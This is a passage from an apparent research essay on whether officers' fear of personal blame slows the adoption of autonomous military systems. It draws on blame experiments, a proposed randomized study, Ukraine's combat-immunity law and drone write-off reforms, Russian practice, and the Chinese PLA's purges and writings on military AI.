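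The result supports the main assumption of the earlier decision model, that a commander bears more of the blame when a new machine fails, but it does not support the size of the gap in blame that the model assumes. The participants were members of the public judging a deliberate war crime, whereas a promotion board judging an accident would have different rules and a different relationship with the officer.

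If armed forces assign blame as these participants did, pilots and commanders would have opposite incentives, because replacing a pilot with a machine frees the pilot from blame and exposes the commander who sends it to more. Fear of blame would then discourage commanders in particular from using autonomous systems, even if junior members were happy to hand over the task.

Other research supports the model's distinction between acting and failing to act. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people consistently blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. Tossell and colleagues write that people blame humans more for harmful action and robots more for harmful inaction. On these findings, a commander who leaves a machine unused would be blamed less for any resulting harm than one whose action caused the same harm.

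### The moral crumple zone and the machine as scapegoat

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the system and of the organisation that built or bought it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The second Patriot shootdown of 2003 nearly became an example, because the Army's board wanted to reprimand a tactical director who, by one account, had not meant to fire.

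Responsibility without direct control is already normal in some military jobs. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of the F/A-18, whose pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies the take-off more safely. The pilot remains responsible, but the Navy instructs pilots in its manual to stay "out of the loop". A pilot who follows that instruction has a good defence if something goes wrong. Kahn expects armed forces to write rules that make commanders and operators responsible for accidents with autonomous systems, as they already do for ships that run aground. Whether those rules discourage use may depend on whether they also specify what users must do to avoid blame.

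*The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* summarises the philosopher John Danaher's argument that making commanders answer for everything their robots do could stifle the development of useful machines. The blame explanation for slow military adoption relies on the same mechanism, but Danaher offers it as a possibility and has not measured it.

Commanders might also use a machine to deflect blame. An officer could authorise a risky strike on a computer's recommendation and later say that the computer had been wrong. Fear of blame would then speed up adoption.

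Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested blame deflection with real money. Participants solved logic puzzles, then chose whether a third person's pay would depend on their own performance or an agent's. The agent was another participant in one version and an algorithm in the other. Participants could then punish or reward each other. Kneer and Christen's summary is that superiors can escape more punishment by delegating to machines than to humans.

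Sending a machine instead of a person increased the general's blame in Kneer and Christen's war scenario but reduced the delegator's punishment in the laboratory. Kneer and Christen call the laboratory result consistent with their own, because people held the general who sent the AI less responsible than they held a human pilot who dropped the bombs. But that comparison is between people doing different jobs, so it doesn't show how a commander's choice between a machine and a person affects the commander's own blame.

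The stakes may explain the difference. A bad score on a puzzle costs somebody a little money, and observers may accept that the algorithm simply did badly. When soldiers die while surrendering, observers may look harder for a person to hold responsible. Neither group of researchers tested this explanation.

Another civilian study suggests that people are more comfortable letting a machine do something wrong than letting a person do it. In one experiment in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, participants chose an agent to report the results of dice rolls after seeing how honestly each candidate had reported in the past. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. They may have had reasons other than fear of punishment, and cheating at dice is very different from ordering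 an air strike.

In the military cases covered so far, organisations more often defended the machine and blamed its users, as the Navy did with its wartime torpedoes and with Aegis. An organisation that has bought a machine has reasons to protect the machine's reputation, so a commander who plans to blame it may find that superiors disagree.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have directly tested whether personal liability changes officers' decisions to use autonomous systems. In such a test, researchers would vary only what officers are told about who will answer for a failure, then record whether they choose the autonomous system. In a related civilian survey, *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, how they viewed autonomous ambulances and who should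 be responsible for crashes. But a questionnaire at one station cannot show whether personal liability changes what an officer does.

A direct test should recruit serving officers who could face such a decision, such as captains and battalion commanders. Each would plan the same mission and choose between a familiar crewed system and an autonomous one. They would all receive the same test results, for example a 10% failure rate for the crewed system and 6% for the autonomous one. The researchers would then randomly assign each officer to one of four rules.

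| Rule given to the officer | Expected choice if fear of blame matters | Expected choice if only distrust matters |
|---|---|---|
| An inquiry will look for causes and punish nobody who followed procedure | Baseline | Baseline |
| The commander answers personally if the autonomous system fails, but not if the crewed one does | Fewer choose the autonomous system | Same as baseline |
| The commander answers personally if either system fails | More choose the autonomous system than under the second rule, because it fails less often | Same as baseline |
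| A named general has accepted the risk of the autonomous system in writing | About the same as baseline | Same as baseline |

Comparing the second and third rules is the most useful, because it separates the fear of any punishment from the fear of being punished only for using the new machine. The fourth rule resembles the British practice of letting a commander accept a risk that a duty holder will not. Officers might take a general's signature as a sign that the machine is good, so researchers should also ask each officer how often they expect the system to fail. If the rules change officers' choices but not their estimates, distrust of the machine cannot explain the change.

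Officers may not admit that they are thinking about their careers, so their choices are better evidence than their explanations. Interviews afterwards could still help. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) proposes questions for people who work with military AI, such as when during a decision they felt responsible and when they stopped feeling responsible. An officer who felt responsible for the machine's choice of target but unable to influence it would be giving a first-hand account of a moral crumple zone.

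The study would have to be large. If 60% of officers chose the autonomous system under the first rule and 50% under the second, researchers would need about 390 officers in each group, or roughly 1,560 across all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Israeli researchers recruited more people than that, but finding so many serving commanders would be harder.

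Even in a large experiment, participants would know that the penalty is imaginary. An army could get better evidence by changing a real rule in some units before others, choosing the order at random. For example, it could let some battalions write off lost drones with a signature while others continued to investigate each loss, and then compare how often soldiers in each group flew their drones. Small drones would be a natural place to start because soldiers are reluctant to fly them, but the results would apply to the loss of remotely controlled equipment and would not show whether a commander would let an autonomous weapon choose a target.

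## Ukraine and Russia at war, 2022 to 2026

The war in Ukraine is the best test so far of whether a fight for national survival overcomes officers' fear of blame, because both sides adopted drones on an enormous scale after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. By October 2025, drones accounted for nearly 85% of the enemy targets destroyed at the front and for 70 to 80% of Russian casualties, according to the Polish research centre OSW (2025). But when Ukraine eased its rules on lost drones during the war, it did so for the whole army at once, so nobody can compare battalions under the old and new rules.

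Most of these drones were remotely piloted. The most common kind was the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target while watching its video feed. The war is therefore only weak evidence about whether officers will let a machine choose whom to attack.

### Resistance at the top

Some of Ukraine's most senior leaders at first resisted FPV drones, and later those controlled by fibre-optic cable. The cable unwinds behind the drone and carries the video and the pilot's commands, so the enemy cannot jam them. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler that the leaders objected because both kinds of drone seemed low-tech. Russia gained an early advantage while they hesitated. Front-line units needed the drones to avoid losing more ground, and their demands eventually prevailed.

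Kryzhanivska attributes the resistance to prestige and does not suggest that anyone feared punishment if a drone failed. This is one analyst's account. If it is right, this kind of resistance persisted during the war, because leaders doubted fibre-optic drones even after FPV drones had proved their worth. By spring 2026, Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov was reporting increased investment in fibre-optic drones, according to UNITED24 Media.

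### Approval in two weeks

Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an uncrewed system. Steckler reports that Ukraine has cut this to as little as two weeks. One soldier told him that the troops did not worry about the risk of unreliable technology being sent to the front, because they "simply stop using" anything that goes wrong.

In the model of an officer's choice, faster approval probably raises the chance of visible failure, since a briefly tested drone is more likely to fail. Failure is already common, as only about 10 to 20% of small drones reach their targets without help from artificial intelligence. Suppose that 85% of drones fail and that, as in the model's wartime example, the established method fails in 40% of missions and the officer bears 20% of full blame for each failure. The officer's expected blame is then 8.0 units with the established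 method. With the drone, it is 76.5 units if the officer bears 90% of the blame for each failure, and the drone becomes the safer choice for the officer only if that share drops below about 9%.

Ukrainian commanders used the drones anyway, so if the model is roughly right, they bore almost no blame when one missed. The drones' low price may explain this better than any rule. Superiors have little reason to ask who lost a machine that costs a few hundred dollars and carries no crew.

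Hasty approval still burdens soldiers in other ways. Fedorov complained in 2026 of a "zoo" of ineffective drones that troops had to rework in the trenches, according to UNN's *Fedorov wants to eliminate the zoo of solutions in drone procurement*. He ordered the ministry to base its purchases on battlefield data. One person quoted in dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense plans to change the rules* asked how units could return drones with outdated radio frequencies, because this "junk" was filling up their records. In effect, soldiers at the front now do much of the testing that Ukraine used to do before fielding.

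Steckler thinks this approach works for cheap drones that people operate. He expects less tolerance for unreliability in more autonomous machines, because their failures can do more harm.

### Combat immunity

In June 2014 General Viktor Nazarov ordered a transport aircraft carrying paratroopers to fly to Luhansk, in eastern Ukraine. Russian forces shot it down as it came in to land, killing 49 people. A court convicted Nazarov of negligence and sentenced him to seven years in prison. Ukraine's Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2021 because the criminal code allows for justified risk. Under that rule, an officer commits no crime if the goal could not be achieved without the risk and the officer reasonably believed the precautions were sufficient.

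Harust, Chalyi, Demchyna and colleagues (2025), in *Ukraine Military and Wartime Law*, argue that long prosecutions like this one made other officers less willing to take the initiative. They offer no measurements, but parliament took the problem seriously enough to pass a law on "combat immunity" less than three weeks after the 2022 invasion, with 344 votes in favour (Interfax-Ukraine). The law frees military personnel from liability for losing people, equipment or other property if they could not have foreseen the loss with reasonable caution, or if the risk was justified. It does not protect anyone who breaks the laws of war.

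An effective immunity law would reduce the penalty for taking full blame, which the model sets at 100 units, for old and new methods alike. If the law halved that penalty, the expected penalty in the model's starting case would fall from 2.0 units to 1.0 for the established method and from 5.4 to 2.7 for the autonomous system, so the officer would still refuse the autonomous system. Rewards would become more effective, however, because each success would need to bring only about 1.8 units of extra credit, instead of 3.6, to change the officer's mind.

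In practice the law seems to protect officers very little. In *The Legal Institution of Combat Immunity*, Pashynskyi and Stupak, who teach military law at Ukraine's National Defence University, found hardly any combat immunity cases in the country's register of court decisions. In one of the few, a court accepted that a serviceman had lawfully used his weapon while detaining deserters and described the situation as one of combat immunity. It still did not apply the new article of the criminal code, because he had gone beyond what necessity allowed. They add that parliament has not settled how immunity applies to administrative and financial penalties. An officer may therefore have to pay for lost equipment even if no court would convict him.

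Investigators have also weakened the protection the law gives officers. Under the criminal code, an act that qualifies for immunity is not a crime, so Harust and colleagues argue that nobody should open an investigation into it. But the State Bureau of Investigation investigates first and leaves it to a court to release the officer afterwards. An officer can therefore win the case and still go through the investigation and court proceedings he or she feared.

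The Ukrainian National Bar Association's *Combat immunity* describes a 2025 round table where lawyers and officers discussed these problems. One legal scholar called the new article "practically inoperative". Nazarov, by then an adviser to the commander-in-chief, said that "the worst decision is the one that is not made". Liudmyla Buimister, a member of parliament who had joined the armed forces, said commanders worried that they might be judged for every decision. She also said the forces did not review their operations, so a commander had no way to prove that an order had been impossible to carry out.

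Ukraine has also arrested commanders for doing too little. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU and SBI detain generals responsible for failed defence of Kharkiv region* announced the detention of two generals and a colonel, whom investigators accused of failing to protect the region properly when Russia attacked in May 2024. LB.ua's *The case of the generals. Selective justice in manual mode* (2025) criticised the arrests. Although the case did not concern a choice between weapons, it showed other commanders that they could go to prison for failing to act. The US Navy had imposed a milder penalty in 1987, when it relieved the captain of the USS *Stark* for not defending his ship in time.

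Parliament has continued to consider new personal penalties. A bill before it in June 2026 would let courts jail commanders for up to ten days for ignoring soldiers' formal reports, according to Sud.ua's *Commanders face up to 10 days arrest for ignoring military reports* (2026).

### Writing off lost drones

Until autumn 2023, a Ukrainian unit that lost a drone might need up to 40 documents to write it off, which took one to six months. The delay also left soldiers without drones. Fedorov explained that each soldier had a set number and could not replace a damaged one until the unit had written it off, Brovko reports in *The Ministry of Defense has simplified the procedure for writing off property*.

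Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has ten drones and loses one a week. If each write-off takes six months, the team runs out after ten weeks and waits about four months for its first replacement. If each write-off takes three weeks, only about three drones are missing at a time, and the team can fly the other seven.

In September 2023 Ukraine's defence minister signed an order that placed attack drones under the same write-off rule as missiles. Under the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *On Approval of Amendments to the Procedure for Writing Off Military Property* (2023), a unit writes off an attack drone used in combat with a launch record, approved by the unit's own commander, and a record of the drone's technical condition. Ukrainian News Agency's *Defense Ministry allows writing off military property lost in battle* adds that commanders no longer had to investigate the loss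 of attack drones. The ministry simplified the procedure again in 2025 (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Simplified write-offs of equipment and streamlined UAV reconfiguration*).

| | Before October 2023 | From October 2023 | From autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Up to 40 documents | Two records for an attack drone | One record for all of a unit's launches that day, with a fixed list of attachments |
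| Time | One to six months | Up to 20 days | No new limit announced |
| Approval | Higher commands and the ministry | Unit commander, up to 1.5 million hryvnias | Unit commander, up to 1.7 million hryvnias (about $41,000) |
| Further checks | An investigation of each loss | None for attack drones | Officials may not ask for any other document |

The write-off rules reduced the officer's share of blame for losing a drone but not for every other kind of failure, so they could change an officer's choice in a way that general immunity would not. The 2025 version also covers drones that units use up in training and testing, whereas American soldiers had feared an investigation whenever they crashed a drone while training.

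But the reform removed both a supply problem and a source of blame, and nobody has separated the two effects. It also came about 20 months into the full-scale war, when Ukrainian soldiers were already using small drones in large numbers, so the ministry was catching up with them. By Steckler's figures, Ukraine was using about 9,000 drones a day by October 2025. At that rate, the old rule could have required up to 360,000 documents a day, so the army could not have followed it while using that many drones.

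Some investigations seem to have continued after 2023. According to dev.ua, when the ministry studied the problem with 70 units, one person asked it to replace the official investigation of a lost drone with a simpler check that nobody was at fault. Another wanted the same change for engineers who had to write off grenades and mines. BRDO, a Ukrainian policy institute that helped draft the next set of changes, explains in *Write-off of military property* (2025) that the changes were meant to leave soldiers more time for combat missions.

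The old paperwork was meant to stop theft. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Busts Drone Theft Scheme Worth Over $370,000* (2026) reported that in April 2026 prosecutors announced they suspected a unit commander and two civilians of writing off drones and selling them. Babel's *Law enforcement officers exposed a scheme to misappropriate drones* puts the number at about 343 drones over 16 months. In another case, the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU uncovers UAH 12 mln embezzlement in FPV drones procurement* alleges that an official supplied forged handover certificates for drones that never arrived, and that the organizers told personnel to record the drones as lost in action.

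The 343 drones amount to less than an hour's use at the 2025 rate. Other thefts may have gone undetected, but this one hardly justifies making every unit wait six months. The cases do show why an army cannot simply stop asking what happened to its equipment, because a rule that protects honest commanders from blame also makes theft easier.

### Points for confirmed hits

Ukraine also rewards units for using drones successfully. A unit submits video of its strikes, earns points for confirmed hits and spends the points on equipment. *Ukraine showcases new procurement system with UAV acquisition changes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports Fedorov's statement in December 2025 that units had bought 160 ground robots with points.

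The points scheme adds credit for success, which the model's starting case lacks. The credit goes to the unit rather than the officer's career, but a commander whose soldiers depend on drones has an interest in getting more of them. The scheme also discourages caution, because a unit that holds its drones back earns no points. Headquarters sees a video of each hit, so commanders have less opportunity to exaggerate their results than the American units that praised the Shadow drone, which faced no such check.

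One drawback of rewarding success is that a unit without drones cannot score. Andriy Biletskyi complained that the 3rd Assault Brigade had received no FPV drones from the defence ministry for three months, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian military responds to commander's claim of no state-supplied FPV drones*. He said it had received 30 to 40% of what it needed in other periods. The brigade wanted to use drones, so the obstacle was supply.

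The ministry later tried to make units less dependent on points and irregular deliveries. In 2026 it was introducing a guaranteed monthly minimum of drones for each brigade, according to The Public's *The Ministry of Defence has begun auditing losses and minimum drones*. Starting in January 2026, it also let units buy drone parts with their general budgets, according to ArmyInform's *From 2026, the military will be able to purchase drone components* (2025). Before then, they could use only special funds.

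### A separate drone branch

In 2024 Ukraine created the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of its armed forces. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s top drone commander calls out warhead quality problems*, the government wanted to bring drone command, doctrine and purchasing together. The branch also gives drone specialists their own posts and a route to high command, much like the promotion pathway that Rosen thinks lasting innovation needs.

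Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, traded grain before the invasion. He volunteered in 2022, built a small drone team into a brigade and took command of the branch in 2025. Admiral Moffett's young pilots would have needed decades to rise that far. Brovdi's career shows that such a rapid rise was possible, but it is exceptional, so it is weak evidence of how promotion boards treat an ordinary drone captain.

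A drone branch changes the reward for specialising but not the penalties for error. It may also help senior leaders learn about problems. Brovdi publicly criticised the quality of Ukrainian-made warheads, and Defence Blog notes that commanders rarely criticise domestic suppliers so openly. A commander whose whole career depends on drones has good reason to complain when they don't work. The American helicopter officers who took over the Shadow drone did not have the same stake in drones.

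Many of these changes depended on Fedorov, a civilian who had promoted drones as digital minister before he took over the defence ministry. An industry leader told Michigan Public (2026) that Fedorov was "not afraid to take some risk or responsibility". President Volodymyr Zelenskyy dismissed him in July 2026. OSW (2026) notes that Fedorov had harshly criticised the General Staff in public and describes him as a possible rival in the next presidential election, so his dismissal is not clear evidence that Ukraine punishes innovators. However, it leaves his unfinished reforms without their main protector. Rosen's theory would predict that the separate branch will survive his departure more easily than his informal support for risk-takers will.

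### Why most drones still need a pilot

Despite these changes, every uncrewed system in Ukraine still needed at least one pilot as of August 2026, and many needed a crew, according to Steckler. There appears to be no public count of strikes in which a machine chose its own target. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting, which suggests it did not expect machines to replace them soon.

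The most useful autonomy so far is terminal guidance, a limited form in which a pilot selects a target and the drone continues towards it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous. Other software recognises military vehicles in the drone's video or compares the ground with stored images to navigate without satellite signals.

Steckler cites a March 2025 report by the American think tank CSIS, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20% to around 70–80%. The strikes were still not very precise. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for about $300. If a basic drone costs $500 (an assumed price) and 15% arrive, each arrival costs about $3,300. With the module, each drone costs $800, but if 75% arrive, each arrival costs less than $1,100. That saving is large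 enough to give any commander a reason to want the module.

Letting the drone choose the target is much harder. It would have to tell a working tank from a wreck, and a soldier from a civilian, in smoke, in rain and among decoys. The best object-recognition software performs roughly 30% worse on the small computers that drones can carry than in the laboratory. More sensors would help, but they add weight and use power, and a cheap drone has little capacity for either. Navigation by camera works best at high altitude, where satellite images provide a good reference, but FPV drones fly low. In January 2026, the head of one Ukrainian company that makes autonomous drones described talk of swarms (groups of drones that coordinate with one another) as "overstated".

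Fibre-optic drones also reduced the need for autonomy. Jamming is the main reason to want a drone that can act without its pilot, and a cable defeats jamming while leaving the pilot in control. Commanders may choose the cable simply because it is cheaper and already works.

Ukraine's immunity law might protect a commander less well if a weapon chose its own target, because protection depends on whether the commander could have foreseen the harm. Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI was in use almost everywhere but "can make mistakes", so a commander would struggle to argue that one was unforeseeable. This legal risk could become a reason to refuse autonomous weapons once they are reliable. For now, the weapons' technical limits are enough to explain why commanders keep a pilot, and a complete amnesty would not remove those limits.

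### Russia

Russia's army also depended on outsiders for many of its first small drones. Volunteers raised money, bought Chinese quadcopters and built FPV drones for units, while the defence ministry was slow to supply drones. Russian officers had no law like Ukraine's to protect them, and some suffered for giving their superiors bad news. Major General Ivan Popov lost command of an army in July 2023 after he complained about casualties and a shortage of equipment for locating Ukrainian artillery. A court later imprisoned him for fraud, which he denied.

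If honesty is dangerous, officers have a reason to report success even when they have failed. In November 2024 Russia replaced the commander of its southern group of forces, and Russian military bloggers attributed the change to false reports of captured villages near Siversk. If the bloggers were right, headquarters punished the false reports only after planning operations around ground its troops did not hold.

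In September 2024 two experienced Russian drone operators, known as Ernest and Goodwin, died in an infantry assault near Pokrovsk. In a video recorded beforehand, they said their commander had broken up their drone unit and sent them to attack on foot, and they accused him of lying to his superiors about the ground his troops held. Their deaths caused an outcry, and the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, ordered an inquiry. The video gives only the operators' side, but drone crews film the battlefield, so their footage can expose a commander who has reported false successes.

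Russia nevertheless adopted drones on a huge scale. In August 2024 Belousov's ministry set up Rubicon, a centre whose specialised drone units went on to hunt Ukrainian drone crews and supply vehicles. By November 2025 Russia also had a separate drone branch. According to Steckler, Russia makes millions of uncrewed systems a year, and investigators have found that some of its drones contain American Nvidia processors, which can run AI software on board.

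### Less blame or a higher cost of inaction?

Russia's experience is evidence that an army can adopt drones while still punishing its officers harshly. Both armies adopted them, although Russia kept a harsh system and Ukraine's immunity law hardly worked. Both faced an enemy whose drones killed soldiers every day. A commander on either side who went without drones quickly lost soldiers and ground, and could not easily hide the losses.

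The model's wartime case, in which the established method gets worse while the rules on blame stay the same, fits both armies better than a general amnesty does. Refusing drones may also have become riskier for officers, since the Kharkiv arrests show that Ukraine was willing to prosecute commanders for doing too little. Once drones were destroying most of the targets, fighting without them became the unusual choice, and a commander would have to explain it.

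Two armies are too few to settle the question, and facing a dangerous enemy was not the only thing they had in common. Both could build drones from cheap Chinese parts with low-paid labor. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Steckler that its average worker earned $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American worker earns. Each army also copied whatever worked for the other. A rich army with expensive drones might not have adopted them so quickly, however great the danger.

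Blame may have affected how well the two armies learned, even if it did not stop either from adopting drones. Russian volunteers and a centre under the ministry could work around ordinary commanders who had reason to hide failure. Ukraine let units write off losses and asked for video of successes, which gave headquarters better information about both. Nobody has measured how much faster this made Ukraine adapt. Ukraine's army was the more open of the two, but Russia still took an early lead in fibre-optic drones.

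Both armies became used to losing cheap machines, but neither has yet had to decide how to treat a commander whose autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, a failure that is much harder to forgive.

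## China since 2015: political discipline and investment in autonomy

Xi Jinping, who leads both China's Communist Party and its armed forces, began a major reorganisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in 2015. Two years later he told the PLA to speed up "intelligentization", its word for using AI and other advanced technology in war. If personal punishment slows the adoption of autonomous systems, the PLA would be likely to adopt them slowly even with this pressure from the top. Its officers answer to the party as well as to their commanders. It also last fought a war in the late 1970s, against Vietnam, so no enemy has forced it to overlook failures, as has happened to both armies in Ukraine.

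Outsiders know much less about the PLA than about American or Ukrainian forces. Most of the evidence comes from official texts and procurement documents, which rarely record why an individual officer accepted or refused an autonomous system.

### Promotion and party control

Every PLA Army unit from the company upwards has a political officer, who is responsible for morale, discipline and obedience to the party. According to T2COM's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army paper, this officer shares responsibility with the commander. By contrast, the captain of an American warship is solely responsible for the ship. Sharing responsibility could make a Chinese commander less afraid of blame, but the commander also works every day beside someone whose job includes checking that the unit obeys the party.

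The political scientist Daniel Mattingly studied more than 12,000 appointments to top military posts. He found that under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, officers with a career tie to a general on the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, were much more likely to be promoted. Corruption cases later showed that officers had been paying patrons for promotion. Under Xi, career ties became far less important. An officer may therefore have less protection after a failure, though Mattingly's figures do not show whether competence replaced connections.

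Political risk also discourages junior officers from making their own decisions. A 2026 article in the Small Wars Journal argues that modern command networks make this worse, because officers know that Beijing can see what they see and so pass decisions upwards. The argument is plausible, but it is based on how the system works rather than on observed decisions.

### "Peace disease" and honest mistakes

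Chinese leaders complain that their officers avoid realistic preparation for war. In July 2018 the PLA's official newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, declared that "peace disease" had infiltrated every corner of the force, as Chan reported in the South China Morning Post. Inspectors were looking for falsified training data at the time. The Chinese military press also criticises commanders for "passively" keeping their units safe by cutting dangerous training to avoid accidents.

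Exovera's *Constructing a New Military Training System* (2025) lists unrealistic exercises and a lack of fighting spirit among the problems that led the PLA to write new rules on supervising training. Blasko's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2019) found that official criticism of the PLA's fighting and command abilities had become broader and more frequent under Xi. That could mean officers were performing worse, or that Xi wanted newspapers to press them harder. The complaints concern training in general, so they are only indirect evidence about autonomous systems.

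The party also has a rule meant to excuse honest mistakes. In January 2016 Xi told officials to distinguish errors made through inexperience while trying reforms from deliberate breaches of discipline, and in 2018 the party included this in national guidance on encouraging officials to take the initiative. As written, the rule could protect an officer whose experiment with a new drone ends in a crash. But the party decides whether the officer's motives were honest, and there seems to be no published case in which the rule protected an officer after an autonomous system failed.

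New disciplinary regulations at the end of 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results" (Lim, 2026, *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*). An officer whose new machine performs badly in an exercise can therefore get into trouble for hiding the result. If superiors also punish the bad result, the officer's safest choice is to run an exercise in which the machine cannot fail.

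### The purges

The purges reached equipment procurement in July 2023, when the PLA department that buys weapons asked the public to report corruption in its purchases since October 2017. Li Shangfu had run the department for most of that time. He lost his post as defence minister in October 2023, and the party later expelled him for bribery.

In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its joint staff. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reported in September that the party had expelled both. According to Mann's *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026), only two of the Central Military Commission's seven seats were filled by early November, after 33 party expulsions on 29 October. Xi holds one, and the other belongs to Zhang Shengmin, who made his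 career in discipline inspection and, Lim writes, has never commanded troops in the field. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that the party has since promoted him to the Politburo.

None of these officers is known to have been purged because a weapon failed. Ruberry (2026), in *Xi purges top generals for ‘disloyalty’*, says Zhang and Liu were accused of disloyalty and corruption, and Brookings' *Is China’s military as strong as it looks* argues that the purges are mainly about absolute political control. The purges may still have made officers more cautious. The Jamestown Foundation's *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA* notes that Liu was purged even though he had kept a low profile and concentrated on military matters. It concludes that the safest course for other officers is to agree with Xi and suppress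 any professional judgement that contradicts his views.

Officers who want to show that they agree with Xi may adopt autonomous systems faster. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) reports that one official charge against Zhang and Liu was that they had impeded the PLA's modernisation goals for 2027. Some analysts think the two generals had clashed with Xi over the pace of modernisation. Even if the charge is a pretext, it gives officers who read it a reason not to look slow to modernise.

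In the model of an officer's choice, harsher discipline alone does not determine whether the officer adopts the autonomous system. If strict discipline triples the penalty for taking full blame, from 100 units to 300, the expected penalty in the starting case rises from 2.0 to 6.0 for the established method and from 5.4 to 16.2 for the autonomous system. The officer still refuses the autonomous system, because both penalties have risen in proportion. Rewards become less effective, because each success must now earn about 10.9 units of extra credit instead of 3.6 to change the officer's choice. But if superiors treat reluctance to modernise as disloyalty, and the officer's share of blame for the established method's failures rises from 20% to 60%, that method's expected penalty rises to 18.0 units and the officer adopts the autonomous system.

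### Will distrust favour machines?

Analysts disagree about whether the PLA's political system will hold back its use of AI or encourage it. Those who expect it to hold AI back cite how the PLA makes decisions. CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* suggests that centralised decision-making may keep the PLA from using decision-support systems well. Larry Wortzel, a former American military attaché in Beijing, told The Washington Times (2025) that giving political officers equal rank with commanders may hinder rapid decisions with AI. If a computer finds a target in seconds but the officer who sees it has to wait for permission, the PLA loses most of the benefit.

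These analysts infer that the PLA would be slow to use autonomous systems from its structure and, in Wortzel's case, from Chinese military writings. None of them reports a case of an officer turning off a system for fear of punishment. Their argument also applies better to software that advises commanders than to a weapon that chooses its own targets after launch.

The opposite prediction is that leaders who distrust their officers will turn to machines. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests the PLA sent to companies in 2023 and 2024. They suggest that the PLA may want decision-support systems partly because it distrusts its officers' decision-making. In *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an essay for Foreign Affairs, they add that the PLA may be tempted to use such systems as an alternative to a "weak, inexperienced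 officer corps".

The requests show what the PLA wanted to buy but give little evidence of why. Probasco and colleagues cite an earlier essay by Bresnick, rather than the requests, for the claim about distrust. Other armed forces, including America's, are also buying decision-support software, so the PLA's interest in it does not show unusual distrust.

Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, focuses more on loyalty than skill. She writes that if corruption persists among senior officers, leaders could seek AI-enabled command and control to overcome potential disloyalty. An AI system that only gives advice might help an inexperienced officer choose better, but a disloyal officer could ignore it. Leaders would need a system that bypasses the officer or lets Beijing supervise every move. A weapon that acts alone after losing contact would end their reliance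 on the officer, but they could not correct what it did.

Lim doubts that machines can make up for the officers Xi has removed. Decision-support systems often rely on reports about readiness, supplies and personnel. If frightened officers inflate those reports, as some Russian commanders allegedly did when reporting captured villages, the software will give bad advice. Systems that rely on radar or cameras are less vulnerable to false reporting. Lim found no article in the *PLA Daily* that connected false reporting under political pressure to the quality of military AI. He acknowledges that writers may see the connection but be unable to publish it.

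Both predictions could be right, because one concerns leaders, who decide what to buy, and the other concerns unit commanders, who decide whether to rely on it. A force could therefore buy thousands of systems whose users do nothing without permission. Testing the predictions would require records of how units use the systems, which the PLA does not publish.

### What Chinese military writers say about AI

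Chinese specialists have openly expressed doubts about military AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focuses on 59 that discussed obstacles. Authors from the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of those, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. Many worried that users could not understand how AI reached its recommendations. Others feared losing control of a system, hitting friendly forces or killing civilians.

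They also thought China's testing was weak. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face in war, and the PLA lacked common standards for judging such weapons. Its exercises were milder than real combat, so a system trained on them might behave differently in battle. Authors from a naval academy complained that some military data existed only on paper.

These doubts support the view that adoption is slow because the technology is immature. They resemble American concerns, so Chinese discipline need not be their cause. Bresnick does not claim that the writers he studied influence policy, and he warns that censorship may have shaped what they wrote. Openly criticising the PLA can damage a career, so he treated recommendations for improvement as indirect signs of weakness. Writers who fear the consequences may therefore leave out some evidence of how that fear affects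 adoption.

The official position, as stated in the *PLA Daily*, is that AI may process information and suggest options, but only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Lim searched the newspaper's articles by keyword and found 45 in 2018 that gave the commander final authority or responsibility, and 153 in 2025. But articles linking AI to command also roughly tripled, so most of the increase seems to come from greater coverage of the subject.

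This position would make it hard for a Chinese commander to blame the machine, but it does not rule out autonomous weapons. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) reports that the *PLA Daily* preferred a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", with some human oversight. A commander could plan an attack and let a weapon select the targets, which would make the weapon autonomous by the Pentagon's definition.

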